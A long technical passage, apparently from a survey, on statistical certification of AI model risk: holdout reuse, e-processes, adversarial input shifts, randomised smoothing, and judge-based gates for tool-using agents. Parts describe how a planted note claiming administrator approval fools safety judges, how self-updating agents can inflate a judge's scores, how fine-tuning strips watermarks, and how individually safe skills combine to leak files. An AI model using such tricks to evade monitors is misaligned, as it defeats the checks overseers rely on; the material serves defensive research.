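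In RouteCert, the system has to decline in any end state that failed certification. If it instead acquired more inputs and tried again, new cases would reach the later end states and could raise their error rates. Suppose 300 of 1,000 cases are confidently wrong at the first stage, and the other 700 continue to the second, where the system is always right. The first stage fails certification and the second passes. If the developer then sends the 300 cases to the second stage and the system still gets them wrong, that stage's error rate rises from zero to 30%. Baghi shows that a developer can certify policies that continue, but only if they are in the family from the start. With eight end states, this can take another 53 error-free cases in an end state.

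The cascade certificates don't cover the fallback, which is the answer given after every stage has refused. Sun and colleagues count an answer as a loss only if a stage accepts it, so a wrong fallback answer adds nothing to the certified risk. A developer could replace the fallback with a much worse one without affecting the certificate. The fallback was rare in their main experiments, used on three of 300 questions on GSM8K and none on the other benchmarks. But when they ran a three-model version of Dou and colleagues' cascade on MMLU, it used its fallback on 13.7% of questions.

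A certificate for the whole system applies to the mix of requests in the calibration sample and may not hold if that mix changes. If a router errs on 2% of one kind of request and 40% of another, its overall error rate is 5.8% when the harder kind makes up a tenth of the traffic and 21% when it makes up half. Certifying each kind separately removes this dependence, because if every kind has an error rate below 10%, so does any mix of them.

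The guarantee can still fail if the mix of patients changes within the groups. About 24% of the patients in the electrocardiogram test had an infarction label. In a clinic where half the patients had one, the same policy would be wrong in about 15% of the cases it answered, assuming it behaved the same way as before on patients with the label and on those without it.

The choice of model can also go out of date. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, studied pools drawn from 44 models that had responded to harmful requests. They compared the model with the lowest rate of harmful output on the training data with the one that had the lowest rate on the test data. The model chosen in training was worse by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points in random splits, depending on pool size, and by 4.5 to 11.3 points when the test requests came from categories absent from training. *RouteNLP*'s advice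 to monitor a cascade in production applies to every certificate here, because a developer cannot tell from a calibration sample whether the requests have changed since it was collected.

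## Repeated testing and candidates added later

The simultaneous bounds and tests described so far require a developer to fix every candidate before looking at the calibration sample. In practice, developers look at the results, change a candidate and test again on the same sample. The new candidate then depends on the calibration cases, so its measured risk on those cases can be far below its true risk.

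### A good score from 1,000 random predictors

Suppose the right answers to yes-or-no questions are coin tosses, so no predictor can be right on more than 50% of future questions on average. A developer submits 1,000 predictors that answer 1,000 calibration questions at random, and learns only their scores. About half get at least 500 answers right, and those average about 512. The developer keeps these and lets them vote. Their slight advantages on the calibration questions add up, so the majority vote is right on about 71% of those questions, but it is still right on only half of new questions on average.

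Correcting for 1,001 candidates does not help. At δ = 0.1, the corrected upper bound on the error rate is about 36%, but the true rate is 50%. The correction fails because the scores determined which predictors would vote. Different scores would have selected different voters, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible selections. A union bound over all of them adds a margin of 59 percentage points, which gives a valid upper bound of 88% that is too loose to be useful.

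In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe this attack on the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. They prove that k random submissions scored on n labels can produce a false gain of order √(k/n). Picking the highest-scoring of the k submissions gains only about √(log k / n).

A developer can make the same mistake unintentionally. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 random features, random labels, and 10,000 cases each for training and testing. The analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the test cases, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Because the analyst had already used the test set to select features, it could no longer provide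 a valid check of the classifier.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to limit what the developer learns from each test. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, keeps the test cases (the holdout) hidden and answers questions about them:

1. The developer submits a candidate, and the program computes its average loss on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, it returns the training average. The developer learns only that the candidate did not noticeably overfit.
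3. Otherwise the program returns the holdout average plus noise, and subtracts 1 from a budget B.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The noise limits how much any single holdout case can affect the answers, a property called *differential privacy*. This keeps the developer from learning enough about particular cases to fit a candidate to them. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of holdout cases n, as long as fewer than roughly n² candidates overfit.

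However, the constants in the theorem are very large. Suppose a developer wants 1,000 answers within ten percentage points of the truth, with 90% confidence, and fewer than ten of the candidates overfit. The theorem then requires about 16 million holdout cases. Drawing a new sample of 496 cases for each question would take fewer than 500,000 cases in total. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting with only 10,000 holdout cases, but Dwork and colleagues used settings below those their proof requires.

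### Reporting only whether a candidate passed

Much smaller samples are enough if the developer learns only whether each candidate passed. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, apply this to updates of medical software, for which new test data are scarce. The first update either passes or fails, so there are two possible second updates, four possible third updates, and so on. A sequence of T updates therefore has 2ᵀ − 1 possible candidates, and correcting for all of them protects against any strategy the developer follows.

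With ten updates, there are 1,023 possible candidates. Certifying a 10% risk at δ = 0.1 requires 88 error-free cases, compared with 44 for ten candidates fixed in advance. Each further update doubles the number of possible candidates and adds about seven cases. Feng and colleagues use graphical testing to reduce the number of extra cases needed. In their experiments, it approved more of the good updates than earlier methods did.

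Stopping the tests after a set number of passes also reduces the number of possible candidates. Dwork and colleagues use this idea in a second algorithm, SparseValidate. If a developer runs up to 1,000 tests but stops at the tenth pass, there are about 2.7 × 10²³ possible candidates instead of 10³⁰¹. With 1,000 calibration cases, the Hoeffding margin for all of them is 0.168, compared with 0.068 for 1,000 candidates fixed in advance.

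### The Ladder

A competition has to publish scores, not just passes and failures. Blum and Hardt's Ladder publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a step η, only if it beats the previous best by more than η. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Since a score between 0 and 1 can improve by η only about 1/η times, there are relatively few possible sequences of published scores, and a union bound can cover them all.

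For k submissions and n labels, the published best score differs from the true best by at most order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the participants use. No method can do better than order √(log k / n), even for submissions fixed in advance. With 1,000 submissions, 4,000 labels, 90% confidence and the best choice of η by the organiser, the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 22 percentage points. If the 1,000 submissions were fixed in advance, the margin would be 3.5 points.

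Blum and Hardt also offer a version that requires an improvement of at least one standard error and has no η to set. They call this rule mainly heuristic, since it has no proof. In a simulated voting attack on 4,000 labels, its error stayed within the range expected from taking the best of the same number of random submissions, while an ordinary leaderboard became badly wrong. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, it produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, but that competition had little overfitting to correct.

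The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score. The method gives no estimate for a submission that failed to improve on that score, so an organiser cannot use it to certify a second-place model that costs less to run.

### How many adaptive questions a sample can answer

*Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) summarises known limits on using one sample to answer *adaptive* questions about average losses, where each question may depend on the earlier answers. Methods that add random noise can answer about n² such questions from n cases, and no method can answer many more unless the range of possible cases is restricted.

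For k questions and n cases, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of about k^(1/4)/√n (*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, 2017). With 10,000 questions and 10,000 cases, this is about 0.1, ignoring constants. If the developer had fixed the same questions in advance, the exact averages would all be within 0.025 of the truth with 90% probability.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the limit is far lower without randomness. An adversary with unlimited computing power can force any deterministic method into an error above ten percentage points within about n log n questions. If the method sees only a question's values on the sample, the adversary can list every sample consistent with the answers so far and ask a question that rules out a constant fraction of them. Once few remain, the adversary knows the calibration cases and can design a predictor that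 fits only those. If the adversary's computing power is limited, a deterministic method can do as well as a random one, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

*Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) criticizes the earlier proofs of the n² limit for letting the attacker choose the population, because an analyst who already knows the population has little reason to ask about a sample from it. The paper constructs attacks without this advantage, using stronger cryptographic assumptions. The objection matters less for certification, because a vendor who wants a false certificate may know the population well and still benefit from attacking the sample.

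### Checking the evidence after every case

A developer may also want to keep testing one fixed candidate as new cases arrive. An ordinary p-value is unsafe for this, because a candidate whose risk is barely above the limit will almost certainly pass at some point if the developer checks often enough and for long enough.

An *e-process* allows unlimited checking. It is the wealth of an imaginary bettor who starts with 1 and bets that the candidate is good. Each case multiplies the wealth by 1 + μ(α − loss), the factor used earlier for e-values. With a risk limit of α = 0.1 and a stake of μ = 0.5, a right answer multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and a wrong one by 0.55. If the candidate's risk is above the limit, the bettor loses money on average.

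*Ville's inequality* limits how lucky the bettor can be. If the candidate is bad,

P(the wealth ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ

To see why, suppose the bettor stops as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ. The average final wealth is still at most 1, because every bet is unfavourable. The final wealth is at least 1/δ whenever the bettor reaches that level, so the probability of reaching it is at most δ. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* compares this to a gambler who starts with one unit and has little chance of winning the casino's entire capital.

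At δ = 0.1, the developer can therefore certify the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 10, however often they have checked. If the candidate makes no errors, this takes 48 cases at a stake of 0.5, compared with 22 for the exact binomial test. Each error means that about 12 more right answers are needed. At the largest possible stake, 1/(1 − α), 22 right answers are enough, but a single error reduces the wealth to zero. The developer can change the stake from case to case, but must set it before seeing the result.

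### Adaptive Learn then Test

Zecchin and colleagues used e-processes in 2024 to turn Learn then Test into a sequential method. The developer still fixes the K candidates in advance, but can use the results so far to choose which to test next, and can stop at any time. Farzaneh and Simeone convert each candidate's wealth into a p-value by dividing 1 by the highest wealth it has reached. These p-values then go into Holm's procedure or any other procedure that controls the FWER. The guarantee holds whenever the developer stops.

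In the invented run below, three candidates have a risk limit of 10% and a stake of 0.5. At δ = 0.1, a Bonferroni correction requires a wealth of 3/0.1 = 30. After the first 20 cases, the developer tests only the candidate with the most wealth.

| New cases | Tested | Errors | Wealth of A | Wealth of B | Wealth of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | A, B, C | 0, 2, 5 | 2.65 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| 21–40 | A | 1 | 3.69 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
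| 41–60 | A | 0 | 9.78 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| 61–80 | A | 0 | 25.96 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| 81–83 | A | 0 | 30.05 | 0.73 | 0.10 |

Candidate A passes on case 83, after 123 model runs. Testing all three candidates on every case would have taken 249 runs. If the developer wants to return to B, the tests should use new cases, because A's results on cases 21 to 83 influenced the decision.

Farzaneh and Simeone tried the method on 20 settings of a wireless scheduler, where each test was a simulated episode and the budget was 2,000 episodes. Their rule usually tested the uncertified setting with the most wealth, but chose at random a quarter of the time. With FWER control, it took about 335 episodes to find half as many good settings as random testing found in 2,000. With FDR control, it took about 150. Random testing would also have found that many before using its whole budget, so the rule saved fewer than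 1,665 episodes with FWER control and fewer than 1,850 with FDR control.

### An error budget for every later candidate

A developer who keeps inventing candidates does not know K in advance, so cannot divide δ by it. The alternative is to give the j-th candidate its own failure probability δⱼ, chosen so that the whole infinite series adds up to δ. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, makes the shares proportional to 1/j². With one test per candidate, this gives

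δⱼ = 6δ / (π²j²)

The table shows what each candidate costs when δ = 0.1.

| Candidate | Failure probability δⱼ | Margin with 1,000 cases | Error-free cases needed to certify a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.061 | 0.037 | 27 |
| 10th | 0.00061 | 0.061 | 71 |
| 100th | 0.0000061 | 0.077 | 114 |
| 1,000th | 0.000000061 | 0.091 | 158 |

The hundredth candidate needs 114 error-free cases, compared with 66 if the developer had announced exactly 100 candidates at the start. The shares must not shrink too fast, because if each candidate received half the share of the one before, the hundredth would need 680 error-free cases.

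The budget accounts for the number of candidates, but not for candidates that depend on earlier results. Lonkar therefore requires the developer to freeze each candidate before drawing a new sample for it. Given everything that happened before, the candidate is fixed and the sample is independent of it, so the ordinary bound applies. A union bound covers the whole sequence of candidates. Certifying 100 candidates this way takes about 9,600 new cases in total, even if none of them makes an error. A late candidate that does not depend on the earlier results, such as another company's existing model, can still use the old sample with its own δⱼ.

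This limits an adversary who submits only bad candidates, forever, to at most a 10% chance of ever getting one certified. If each attempt instead had a 10% chance of a false pass, the adversary would almost certainly succeed eventually. The developer must never restart the count, even after a rejection or a change of strategy.

Lonkar designed the method for AI agents that propose changes to their own prompts, memories and tools. These changes can also alter how an automated judge rates the agent's output, which can make the scores misleading. In one simulation, the judge overrated each update's benefit by 0.25, while harmful updates had a true effect of −0.10. A test that used fresh samples but did not correct for the judge's error accepted a harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 runs, about as many as contained one. Lonkar's method, which also compares the judge with a trusted procedure on separate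 cases, accepted no harmful updates. With 5,000 cases in each of the two samples, it accepted 65.7% of the beneficial updates.

### Freezing the candidate and certifying it on fresh data

The simplest rule for a single deployment is to finish all the design work, freeze one candidate, and test it once on cases that haven't influenced any earlier decision. As with Baghi's split sample, this final test needs no correction, even if the developer's search involved a vote by 1,000 random predictors. If the candidate fails and the developer wants to try another, the second test needs its own share of δ and another fresh sample. A developer who expects to need more than one test should therefore divide δ among them before running the first.

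A valid procedure can still give a useless bound. In *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, which appeared in November 2026, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2027) studied watermarks that let a detector recognise a language model's text. Anyone who downloads the model can modify it, which may weaken the watermark. The eight candidates were two original models and copies of them altered by reducing numerical precision, removing weights or fine-tuning.

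For each model, Shekhar and colleagues used calibration data to select the modification that hid the watermark best without making the text much less predictable. They then made no further changes and used new text to compute upper bounds on the detector's miss rate that held for all eight versions at once with 95% confidence. The selected modification was fine-tuning for both models, and on separate test texts the detector missed 71.2% and 88.4% of the watermarked outputs. But all eight bounds were 1.0, the highest value a miss rate can take, and they call the certificate "valid but numerically uninformative".

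The bounds were too loose to be useful mainly because the formula assumes the worst possible change to the model's word probabilities within a measured range. A shortage of data mattered less, since the allowance for sampling error added at most two percentage points to each bound. The formula gave no useful limit even for the unmodified models, whose observed miss rates were 5.2% and 14.6%. Counting misses directly would have worked much better. At the same confidence for eight versions, the exact binomial bound on the test results is about 8% for the first unmodified model and 78% for its fine-tuned copy.

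## An adversary who chooses the inputs or combines routes

A certificate based on sampled cases limits an average over the population those cases came from. Suppose a developer has correctly certified that a system errs on at most 1% of requests. An adversary who knows some of the inputs that cause errors can submit only those, making the system fail every time. The certificate is still true, because it covers only requests drawn from the original population. A simultaneous guarantee does not help, because it covers any choice of candidate, and this attack works on a single fixed model. A certificate for the largest loss over all routes does not help either, because it covers any choice of route but only for inputs drawn at random.

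An adversary can sometimes find a failing input in few attempts. If the system always fails on the same 1% of inputs, an adversary who tries random ones needs 100 attempts on average to find a failure, and can then submit that input repeatedly. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the average to only 1,000 attempts.

### Limits on how far the inputs can shift

The certificate gives partial protection if something limits how much the adversary can change the mix of inputs. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in the calibration population, Q(x) its probability in the adversary's traffic, and r(x) the system's average loss on it. If Q(x) is at most c times P(x) for every input, the argument used earlier for an adversary who shifts the choice among models also applies to inputs:

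risk under Q = Σ Q(x) r(x) ≤ c · Σ P(x) r(x) = c · R

A risk of 1% can rise to at most 10% with c = 10, but with c = 100 the bound is 100%, which gives no protection. To guarantee a 10% limit against an adversary with c = 10, the developer has to certify a 1% limit, which takes 230 error-free cases instead of the 22 needed to certify 10%.

Whether the adversary can reach c · R depends on how the failures are spread across inputs. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) considers the worst risk over all subpopulations that make up at least a share a of the population. Moving all traffic to such a subpopulation multiplies an input's probability by at most 1/a, so this is the same adversary with c = 1/a. The worst risk is the average of r(x) over the share a of inputs where r(x) is highest. Suppose c = 10 and two systems each have a risk of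 1%. If the first always fails on the same 1% of inputs, the adversary can raise its error rate to 10%. If the second fails at random 1% of the time on every input, its error rate stays at 1% for any mix of inputs.

A developer who sees only one loss per input cannot tell these systems apart. Li and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict the loss from chosen attributes, such as age and race, and correct for that model's errors. In their data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of the patients, and protecting a group of that size requires c = 20.

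The developer also needs a reason to believe that a particular value of c holds. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) calibrates a similar limit, on how much more likely an action may be under a new policy than under a trusted one. The system's owner can enforce this limit because the owner runs the policy, but the method assumes that the input distribution stays the same. Nobody can enforce a value of c on an outsider who can type anything, and a single request that could never occur in the calibration population makes c infinite.

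It is easier to limit the adversary's share of the traffic. If an adversary writes 5% of the requests and the rest still come from the original population, a system with a 1% risk errs on at most 5.95% of all requests. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) gives the general bound, which is that the expected loss rises by at most the *total variation distance* between the old and new populations. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two populations. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version for conformal risk control that sums this distance over all n calibration cases, so each case can come from a different population. But when 1,000 calibration cases share one population and the new case comes from a population at a distance of 0.05, this version adds 50 to the limit, while the simpler bound adds 0.05.

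A limit on the adversary's share of requests protects the average over all users, but the predictor can still fail on every request the adversary makes. The limit therefore offers little protection when one failure is enough to do the damage, for example by revealing a password.

### Calibrating the worst loss near each case

Many attacks start from an ordinary input and change it slightly, by altering some pixels or adding a few words. The developer can state in advance the set B(x) of all altered versions of x that the adversary may submit. For each calibration case, the developer then records the largest loss over that set:

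L̃(x) = max L(x′) over all x′ in B(x)

This gives one number between 0 and 1 per case, so the usual certificates apply, as they did for the largest loss over several routes. For example, if no permitted change causes an error on any of 22 cases, the error rate under attack is at most 10% with 90% confidence.

Angelopoulos and colleagues' adversarial version of conformal risk control sets the predictor by applying the usual rule to the largest loss an adversary can cause on each calibration case by changing its input. The expected worst-case loss on a new case is then at most α, even if the adversary knows the model, the calibration sample, the setting and the right answer. But the input must come from the calibration population before the adversary changes it. An adversary who can also make some of these original inputs up to c times as likely can raise the expected loss to as much as cα.

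*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) bounds the same quantity using only the training cases, with no test data. The method covers a family of predictors fitted by optimisation, including support vector regression. The bound remains valid for larger changes than those used in training, so a developer can train against weak attacks and still assess strong ones.

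For most models, the hard part is computing the largest loss. If the adversary may insert 16 tokens at one position, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁸⁰ possible insertions. Running a few attacks may miss the change that causes an error, and the recorded loss is then too low for the certificate to be valid. The developer therefore needs an upper bound on L̃, which requires some knowledge of how the model responds to changes.

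### A certificate for altered images

*Randomised smoothing* provides such a bound for image classifiers. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer appears with probability p. For any image within distance r of the original, that answer still has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. If this lower bound is above one half, no change of size up to r can alter the answer.

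Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, used 2,000 passes through the model per image for this certificate. Their cheaper method, ProxC, runs it only on the calibration images. For a new image, it adds noise once and approves the answer if the model's confidence is above a cutoff λ. A *false approval* occurs when ProxC approves an answer that the adversary has changed. To keep the false approval rate at or below α, the developer does the following:

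1. Run the smoothing certificate on each calibration image. Only images that fail it can lead to a false approval.
2. Add noise once to every calibration image. For each cutoff λ, count the images that failed the certificate but would be approved.
3. Choose the lowest λ at which (count + 1)/(n + 1) is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

The limit in the last step is stricter than α because the adversary's change can make approval more likely. The smoothing formula guarantees that a false approval rate within this limit stays at or below α after the change.

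The table shows ImageNet results for a standard network, with α = 5% and σ = 0.5. The second column is calculated from the formula.

| Size of change r | Limit used in calibration | Certified by smoothing | Approved by ProxC | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 78.8% | 72.9% | 4.17% |
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.25% |
| 0.50 | 0.41% | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.26% |
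| 0.75 | 0.08% | 45.5% | none reported | none reported |

A change of size 0.14 can move one colour value of one pixel by 14% of its range, or many values by much less. At that size, ProxC needed 51 passes per image, 50 of them to choose the answer, instead of 2,000. It approved fewer images, and 48.5% of all images were both approved and correctly classified, compared with 56.1% for smoothing.

The result at 0.75 is missing because a limit of 0.08% requires about 1,200 calibration images, even if none leads to a false approval, and Zargarbashi and colleagues used between 200 and 500. A variant they tested, which runs up to 20,000 passes on each calibration image, approved 38.9% of images at this size with a larger network.

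Text was harder. For a news article classifier, ProxC approved 70.7% of cases when the adversary could insert one token and 4.5% with five tokens.

Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the adversary must not control which original images arrive. The 5% limit is an average over all images, so an adversary who alters only images from an unusually difficult class may exceed it.

### A bound for agents that use tools

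An AI agent can send email, move money or edit files, and many of these actions are hard to undo. A common safeguard uses a second model, called a *judge*, to score each proposed action, and a gate to block the action if its score is above a threshold. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) bounds the probability that such a gate lets through at least one violation during an episode of H steps.

Without an adversary, the developer uses conformal risk control on known violations to choose a threshold at which the judge misses a violation with probability at most δ/H. By the union bound, the probability of a miss anywhere in the episode is at most H · δ/H = δ.

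The adversary can change what the judge reads, for example by adding up to a fixed number of tokens to the output of a tool, but cannot change the action being judged. Let η be the largest increase in the judge's miss rate that any permitted change can cause, at whatever threshold is worst. The miss probability at each step is then at most δ/H + η, and adding up the steps gives

P(at least one violation gets through) ≤ min(1, δ + H·η)

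With δ = 5% and 20 steps, an η of 1% raises the limit to 25%, and an η of 5% leaves no guarantee. The 25% limit is close to what can happen in a bad case. If every step is a violation and the misses are independent, a miss rate of 1.25% per step (0.25% + 1%) lets at least one violation through in 22% of episodes.

The developer, or someone the developer trusts, must supply a verified upper bound on η. The calibration data cannot provide it because they contain no attacks. Testing attacks gives only a lower bound. In Ray's tests, one fixed 16-token note claiming an administrator's approval raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. An η of 20% makes the risk bound useless after five steps. Ray measured these increases at a single threshold, so they do not show how much a calibrated gate would miss.

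If someone could prove that η is below δ/H, the developer could calibrate each step to δ/H − η and recover the original limit δ. For 20 steps and δ = 5%, η would have to be below 0.25%.

Dividing δ by H also takes a lot of data. In the same example, the developer needs at least 399 known violations. Ray therefore offers a version that needs only 19 episodes, because it treats a whole episode as one case and records whether any violation got through. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) also calibrates on complete episodes. It requires exchangeability only between episodes, so the steps within an episode can depend on each other in any way.

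Small samples can force a gate to block everything. Ray tested 23 judges on data with 35 violations, using half for calibration. That left at most 18 violations for calibration, but a 5% limit needs at least 19 even for a single step, so every judge's gate had to block all requests, however good the judge was. At a 10% limit, one of the better judges missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests.

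Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. In 389 pairs of runs with and without a particular gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. Episodes recorded without the gate may therefore not be exchangeable with those recorded with it, so the developer should calibrate on runs that include the gate.

### Counting the paths

If the adversary can choose a route at every step, the candidates are sequences of routes, or *paths*. With K routes and H steps, the adversary can use any of Kᴴ paths, whereas in a cascade with a fixed rule, the system determines the path for each request. The table shows the requirements for certifying every path separately with a Bonferroni correction, for five routes and α = δ = 0.1. A single path would need 22 error-free runs.

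| Steps | Paths | Error-free runs per path | Runs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 38 | 190 |
| 4 | 625 | 83 | 51,875 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 175 | 1.7 billion |

Each extra step adds only about 15 runs per path but multiplies the number of paths by five, so the total computation soon becomes impractical.

If the developer runs all 625 paths on the same tasks and none ever fails, 22 tasks are enough to certify them all. The largest loss over all paths is then zero on every task, and one bound on that loss covers every path. This certificate is also stronger, because it covers an adversary who picks a different path for each task or chooses the next route after seeing the previous output. The developer needs the 83 runs when some paths fail and they want to certify the others individually. Those certificates cover only an adversary who uses the same path for every task, and the developer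 has to block the paths that failed.

Both approaches assume that the adversary can only choose the route. An adversary who can also rewrite the text passed from one step to the next has far more than Kᴴ options.

### Harm that no single step causes

If a sequence fails exactly when at least one of its steps fails, a developer can bound its risk by certifying each step instead of running whole paths. The risk lies between the largest step risk and the sum of the step risks, as with the largest loss over several routes. Four steps with a 5% risk each can give anything from 5% to 20%. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) explains that the steps of an AI system share inputs and a model, so their errors tend to occur together and the sum is usually too pessimistic.

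The same gap affects a model's stated confidence. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that a model can report the right confidence at each step, on average, and still be wrong about the chance that the whole sequence succeeds. If each of two steps succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that both succeed can be anywhere between 80% and 90%. In experiments with up to 50 steps, they found that errors within a sequence were linked, and that averaging over all steps could hide overconfidence in the later ones.

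Long conversations make the problem worse. If each reply has at least a 99% chance of being safe, whatever came before it, the chance that 50 replies in a row are all safe is only guaranteed to be at least 60.5% (0.99^50). *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) aims for a tighter bound by grouping the states of a conversation and bounding the transitions between them.

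Summing the risks of individual steps does not give an upper limit on the risk of the whole sequence when harm comes from a combination of steps. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a private file and to send messages, but not to send the file's contents to a stranger. If the developer scores each action separately, every loss is zero and so is the sum of the risks, yet the sequence can leak the file every time. The sum is a valid limit only if every harmful sequence contains a step that counts as a failure. To cover harm from combinations, the developer has to define the loss on the outcome of the whole sequence.

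*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this with a model of capabilities and rules. Under each rule, certain capabilities together produce another one, and a set of capabilities is safe if applying the rules repeatedly never produces anything forbidden. The counterexample needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and a forbidden f, and the rule that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. An agent with u₁ is safe and so is an agent with u₂, but the two together are not.

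A computer can quickly check a given group of agents for unsafe combinations by pooling their capabilities and applying the rules until they produce nothing new. The result involves no sampling, so it holds for every input and every order of actions. But it depends on a complete list of rules, and one missing rule can hide an unsafe combination. Spera also examined 900 recorded tasks that used several tools, and found that 42.6% contained a capability that depended on several others at once. This shows such dependencies are common, but not how many could cause harm.

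### Evaluating groups of models and tools

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that adversaries can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe alone. Certifying each model separately does not rule this out, because each certificate covers a model used by itself, without another model's output to work from.

Later work has begun to measure groups. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied *skills*, the packages of instructions and scripts that users install to extend an agent. They collected 1,520 from a public registry and checked their capabilities against ten forbidden combinations, such as both reading files and sending data over the network. Individually, 651 skills matched none of the ten, but an automatic scan found a forbidden combination in 22.25% of the 211,575 pairs these skills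 form.

After a human audit of 200 matches, Wang and colleagues estimated that 18.2% of all the scan's matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%) and the rest were false alarms. Under a further assumption, it follows from this estimate that about 4% of all pairs are risky. The scan covers only pairs and only ten combinations. It doesn't cover the 45.8 million groups of three that the 651 skills form, and such a group can be unsafe even if every pair in it is safe.

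Certifying every pair statistically at α = δ = 0.1 would take 139 error-free runs per pair, or about 29 million runs in total, far more than a scan needs. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) points to combinatorial interaction testing, an older field that looks for software faults triggered only by particular combinations of settings.

Other researchers propose testing whole systems. *Emergence World* (2026) warns that a model certified in isolation may behave unsafely among models from other companies, and recommends tests in representative mixtures. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call for audits of complete systems alongside evaluations of single models. If a mixture and the way people use it are fixed, a developer can certify it as one system, using the same methods as for a router. But an adversary can bring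 in a model from outside the mixture, and the number of possible groups grows quickly. Adding one model to ten creates 1,024 new groups, counting the new model by itself.

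## Models with equal risk and different predictions

Risk is an average over a population, so a certificate that every candidate has low risk does not determine what decision a particular person will get. If one certified model approves a loan applicant and another rejects them, the lender can use either without violating the guarantee. In this section, the chooser uses one model for everyone but may pick it with a particular person or group in mind.

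### The Rashomon set

The *Rashomon set* contains all models whose performance is within a chosen tolerance of the best. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give credible but conflicting accounts of the same crime. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define it for a class of models H, such as all linear classifiers, and a tolerance ε:

Rashomon set = all h in H with R̂(h) ≤ R̂(best) + ε

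One recommendation is to choose an ε large enough that the set probably includes the model that will do best in use. With 50 models and 1,000 cases, Hoeffding's inequality puts every measured error rate within 5.9 percentage points of the true one, with 90% confidence. The model with the lowest true error rate could therefore have a measured error rate up to 11.8 points above the lowest measured rate.

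### Ambiguity, discrepancy and the viable prediction range

Marx and colleagues measure disagreement from a baseline, the model that the provider would normally use:

- *Ambiguity* is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set gives a different answer from the baseline.
- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of people whose answers would change if the provider replaced the baseline with a single other model from the set.

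The two can differ widely. In an example by Marx and colleagues, four linear classifiers are equally accurate on 100 cases, which form four groups of 25:

| Group | Right answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | no | no | no |

Each model misclassifies one group, and no linear classifier does better. Any two models give different predictions on 50 cases, so discrepancy is 50%. Every case gets different predictions from at least two of the models, so ambiguity is 100%. On COMPAS, a real dataset about reoffending, a model 1% less accurate than the best one gave different predictions for over 17% of people, and the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%.

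*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) defines a person's *viable prediction range* as the range from the lowest to the highest probability estimate that any model in the set gives them. In one of the paper's examples, two models with almost equal performance make the same yes-or-no prediction for every case, but estimate one case's risk at 9.3% and 40.0%. A lender that sets interest rates by estimated risk would charge that person very different rates under the two models. All the models can make the same mistake, so the range is not a confidence interval.

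### Two classifiers with risk α disagree on at most 2α of cases

When two yes-or-no classifiers disagree about a case, exactly one of them is wrong. If both have risk at most α, then

P(they disagree) = R₁ + R₂ − 2 · P(both are wrong) ≤ 2α

Two models that each have risk at most α can disagree on at most 2α of cases. They reach this limit if both have risk α and are never wrong on the same case. If their risks are equal, each is wrong on half of the cases they disagree about, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either one.

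The share of cases on which K models do not all agree can be as high as Kα. At least one model is wrong whenever their answers differ, so a certificate for the largest loss on each case also limits this share.

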